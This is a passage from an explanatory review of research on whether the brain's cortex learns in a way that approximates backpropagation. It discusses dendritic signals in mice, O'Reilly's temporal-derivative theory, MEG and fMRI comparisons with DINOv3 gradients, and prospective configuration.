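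Second, the rule linking the neurons to the screen was in the experimenters' computer. No pathway in the mouse's brain contained it beforehand, so a feedback connection had no forward weight to copy. The mouse must have learned from experience which neurons helped. It could have learned this by trial and error, and the signals in the dendrites could be a result of that learning. Testing whether errors pass through several stages would require recording neurons that influence the controlling neurons but don't control the screen themselves, and checking whether their signals depend on the strength of that influence.

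The difference between signals in dendrites and in cell bodies may be fairly general. Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026) report in *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata* that the two also carry different information in the frontal cortex of mice learning a movement task.

### Errors as changes over time

The psychologist Randall O'Reilly argues in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, a June 2026 preprint, that cortical neurons do not need a separate error signal in their dendrites. He proposes that the error is the change in a neuron's activity between a prediction and the outcome that follows. The theory is his own, and he has developed it since the 1990s. He concludes that no other current theory is sufficient, and he calls this conclusion deliberately provocative.

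In his account, the cortex repeats a cycle of roughly 200 milliseconds. During the first half, many cortical areas together activate a prediction in the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus connected to most of the visual cortex. During the second half, a few very strong inputs from lower areas replace the prediction with what happened. The pulvinar sends its current activity back to the cortex throughout the cycle, without calculating the difference between prediction and outcome, so the cortex receives the prediction first and the outcome second.

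Connections between cortical areas run in both directions, so the effect of an outcome spreads between them. Suppose a neuron in a middle layer fires at 20 spikes per second while helping to make a prediction. The outcome then makes the neurons above it more active than predicted, and their feedback raises its rate to 22. This change of +2 depends on the error above and the strength of the connection that carried it, much as in backpropagation. O'Reilly showed in 1996 that such changes can approximate the gradient. The approximation is best when the connections in the two directions match, so his theory could use a mechanism like spike-based alignment.

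A synapse would then have to respond to changes in activity instead of its overall level. Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026), including O'Reilly, tested this in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*. They stimulated pairs of connected neurons outside the living animal. Both neurons fired at 25 or 50 spikes per second for 100 milliseconds, and then at 25 or 50 for another 100. After ten repetitions, they measured the strength of the synapse.

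| First 100 ms | Second 100 ms | Spikes per neuron | Change in the synapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per second | 50 per second | 7.5 | Stronger |
| 50 per second | 25 per second | 7.5 | Weaker |
| 25 per second | 25 per second | 5 | None |
| 50 per second | 50 per second | 10 | None |

A simple Hebbian rule predicts the greatest strengthening in the last row, where both neurons fire most, and the same change in the first two rows, which have equal numbers of spikes in a different order. The contrastive Hebbian rule, which the hippocampus model C-HORSE also uses, correctly predicts the result in all four rows. It subtracts the earlier product of the two neurons' activities from the later one, which gives 50 × 50 − 25 × 25 = 1,875 for the rising pattern, −1,875 for the falling pattern and zero for steady firing.

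O'Reilly suggests that two enzymes perform the subtraction. Both respond to the calcium that enters an active synapse. CaMKII, which strengthens the synapse, would respond quickly and so reflect the outcome. DAPK1, which weakens it, would respond slowly and retain a trace of the prediction.

These results are striking evidence that the order of activity matters, but both papers are preprints and other laboratories have not yet repeated the experiment. The sending and receiving neurons also always changed together, so the experiment did not test the important case in which only one of them changes. This case matters because a gradient depends on the sender's activity multiplied by the receiver's error. A useful follow-up would first hold the sender at 50 spikes per second while the receiver's rate rises, which should strengthen the synapse. It would then hold the receiver steady while the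 sender's rate rises. Strict gradient descent predicts no effect in this second condition, because a receiver that doesn't change has no error, whereas the contrastive rule predicts strengthening.

The experiment also does not show that changes in cortical activity represent errors in normal life. Activity rises for other reasons, such as when a light comes on or an animal starts to pay attention. Unless the cycle of predictions and outcomes distinguishes these changes from errors, they would alter synapses when there is no error to correct.

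O'Reilly's broader argument is that a sufficient theory of the cortex must approximate backpropagation, because no other method is known to train networks that approach human intelligence. This is a reason to take such theories seriously, but a brain could use a method that engineers have not found, or a less powerful one that succeeds because of inherited structure and well-chosen experience. O'Reilly dismisses Hebbian learning on the grounds that nothing suggests it can train deep networks. Passi and colleagues' eleven-layer network is a partial counterexample. It built recognisable features from local statistics, but needed supervision to perform really well.

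The theory also allows another interpretation of the mouse experiment. O'Reilly describes a second kind of plasticity, in which strong activity in the far dendrites causes rapid and often temporary learning in neurons that send signals out of the cortex. Francioni and colleagues recorded from the layer that contains these output neurons. The dendritic signals they found could therefore belong to a fast process for adjusting outputs, while slower learning elsewhere in the cortex relies on changes over time.

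### Gradients in the wrong place and at the wrong time

If the human brain sends gradients backward through its visual areas, brain scans might show them. In a May 2026 preprint, *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues looked for them with the encoding scores that researchers use to compare networks with brains. They predicted brain responses both from a network's activity and from the gradients that backpropagation computes for the same image.

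Their main network was DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns without labels. They used scans of eight people who had each viewed 10,000 photographs to find where in the brain each layer fitted best. To find when each layer fitted best, they used magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings from four people who had viewed 22,500 images. MEG measures the magnetic fields produced by brain activity many times a second.

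They derived three predictions. The gradients should predict brain responses, do so later than the network's ordinary activity does, and appear in reverse order, from the deepest layer back to the first.

The first prediction held for all eight networks the researchers tested. Gradients and ordinary activity together also predicted the brain's responses better than ordinary activity alone, mainly in later visual areas and between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after the image appeared. This improvement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a gradient depends nonlinearly on the image and can therefore supply features that a linear map could not extract from the ordinary activity. Those features might help predict the brain's responses even if the brain computes no gradients.

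The other two predictions failed. For ordinary activity, deeper layers best matched areas farther from the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, with a correlation of 0.35 between depth and distance. If each area received the gradients for its own layer, the correlation for gradients should also be positive, but it was −0.27. In the MEG data, the match between ordinary activity and the brain peaked in layer order, starting with the early layers. The gradients should have peaked in the reverse order, starting with the deepest layer, but those for all layers peaked together, at the same time as the final layer's ordinary activity.

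The spatial correlations are weak. They account for 12% and 7% of the variation between areas, and the negative one only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). This is too weak to support the conclusion that the brain reverses the order of the gradients. The evidence that the expected order is absent is stronger, because the timing and location results agree. Raugel and colleagues kept only 30 MEG samples per second, so a fast backward sweep through several areas might cover just three or four samples. But the forward order was visible at that resolution, so poor time resolution is unlikely to explain why the expected order was missing.

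A more serious limitation is that the gradients were computed from DINOv3's training objective, which is to match the outputs of a slowly changing copy of itself. A brain that used backpropagation to predict what happens next, or to guide action, would have different gradients. The participants were also adults looking at ordinary photographs, and they may have had little to learn from them.

The test also assumes that gradients appear directly as activity, which O'Reilly denies. In his theory, the neuron that fires at 20 spikes per second and then at 22 has an error of 2, but almost all of its activity at either moment represents the image. A map from gradients to activity at a single moment would mostly fit the 20. A fairer test of his theory would predict the change in activity from early to late in the response. Raugel and colleagues take their framework from a 2020 review by Timothy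 Lillicrap and colleagues, who also favour the idea that differences in activity encode gradients, so the same test would be worth running for that account.

The result is some evidence against accounts based on dendrites, since currents in the dendrites of pyramidal cells produce much of the MEG signal. But a sensor outside the head measures the summed signal from thousands of cells. If neighbouring cells receive opposite teaching signals, as in the mice, these would largely cancel.

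The study is therefore evidence against a version of backpropagation in which a distinct wave of error activity travels back through the visual areas, but not against gradient-following in general. Raugel and colleagues accept that their findings do not contradict the theoretical case for such mechanisms.

### Changing the activity before the weights

In some theories, the brain reduces error in a way that differs from backpropagation even in principle. *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) proposes prospective configuration, in which the brain first settles into the pattern of activity that learning should produce, and only then changes its synapses to make that pattern more likely.

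They illustrate it with a bear that has learned to expect the sound of water and the smell of salmon whenever it sees a river. If an ear injury then prevents the bear from hearing the water, it should stop expecting the sound but continue to expect the smell.

Suppose the sight of the river activates one hidden neuron, which predicts both sound and smell, and all three weights are 1. The sound's error is 1 and the smell's is 0. With a learning rate of 0.2, backpropagation lowers the weight to the sound to 0.8. It also lowers the weight from the river to the hidden neuron to 0.8, because that weight contributed to the error. The next time the bear sees the river, it predicts 0.64 for the sound and only 0.8 for the smell, even though its original prediction of the smell was correct.

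In prospective configuration, the hidden neuron's activity changes first. It settles at 2/3, the value that minimises the total squared mismatch with the river's input, the missing sound and the smell that is still present. The smell is stronger than this lower activity predicts, so the weight to the smell increases. With a learning rate of 0.5, the bear next expects the sound at 0.65, almost the same as before, but the smell at 0.93. The weight change lowers the error and follows the negative gradient fairly closely, with a cosine of 0.92, but its departure from the gradient protects the older knowledge.

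Song and colleagues report that this way of learning also reproduces patterns in several experiments on people and rats. If they are right, a cosine close to 1 would be the wrong thing to look for in the brain. In their theory, though, learning still reduces the total mismatch throughout the network step by step.

### Changes without reward, and machinery that builds itself

A good deal of change in the cortex seems to need neither tasks nor rewards, though many theories of error-driven learning began with them. Zhong and colleagues (2025) recorded up to 90,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice running through virtual corridors (*Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, *Nature*). Some mice learned which wall textures led to a reward, while others saw the same textures without any reward.

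Most of the changes in the first group's visual cortex also occurred in the second group's. They were largest in a set of higher visual areas towards the middle of the brain. Only the rewarded mice developed a signal, in a different set of areas, that rose as a reward approached. Mice that had already seen the textures without reward were later faster to learn a task that used them, so the changes were useful.

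This rules out reward errors as the main cause of those changes, and it is consistent with the visual system slowly becoming tuned to common features through ordinary looking. Either a Hebbian rule or gradient descent on errors in predicting what comes next could still explain the changes. To distinguish them, an experimenter could show mice two equally frequent textures, one in a predictable place and one not, and measure which changes the cortex more. Gradient descent would change it more for the unpredictable texture, which causes larger prediction errors, while a simple Hebbian rule would change it equally for both.

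A group at MIT has suggested that theories should also be judged by whether the model organises itself. Michalowski (2026), in *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery*, describes their paper, which Qianli Liao, Liu Ziyin, Yulu Gan, Tomaso Poggio and Mark Harnett published in *PNAS* in October 2026. Harnett also led the study of dendrites in mice. The group argues that a plausible model of the brain should build even the machinery that adjusts its connections, because a brain has no engineer to install a feedback pathway. They show that randomly connected units, following simple rules about how and when connections change, can organise themselves into a network that learns from data.

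Spike-based alignment meets only part of this standard. It can match a feedback connection to a forward one, but someone must first provide both connections and decide which carries errors. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics research, summarises related work that goes further. In that work's simulations, gradient learning arose quickly from simple evolutionary dynamics that never explicitly computed a gradient. If that holds for real circuits, following a gradient may be common in nature, and finding it in the cortex would be weak evidence that the cortex resembles an engineered network in other ways.

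However, a brain may not need to organise itself from random connections. Genes guide the growth of many pathways before an animal has any experience, including the broad feedback connections between cortical areas. Natural selection could have favoured inherited wiring that needs only fine adjustment during life, and a learning rule that depends on that wiring would then be plausible.
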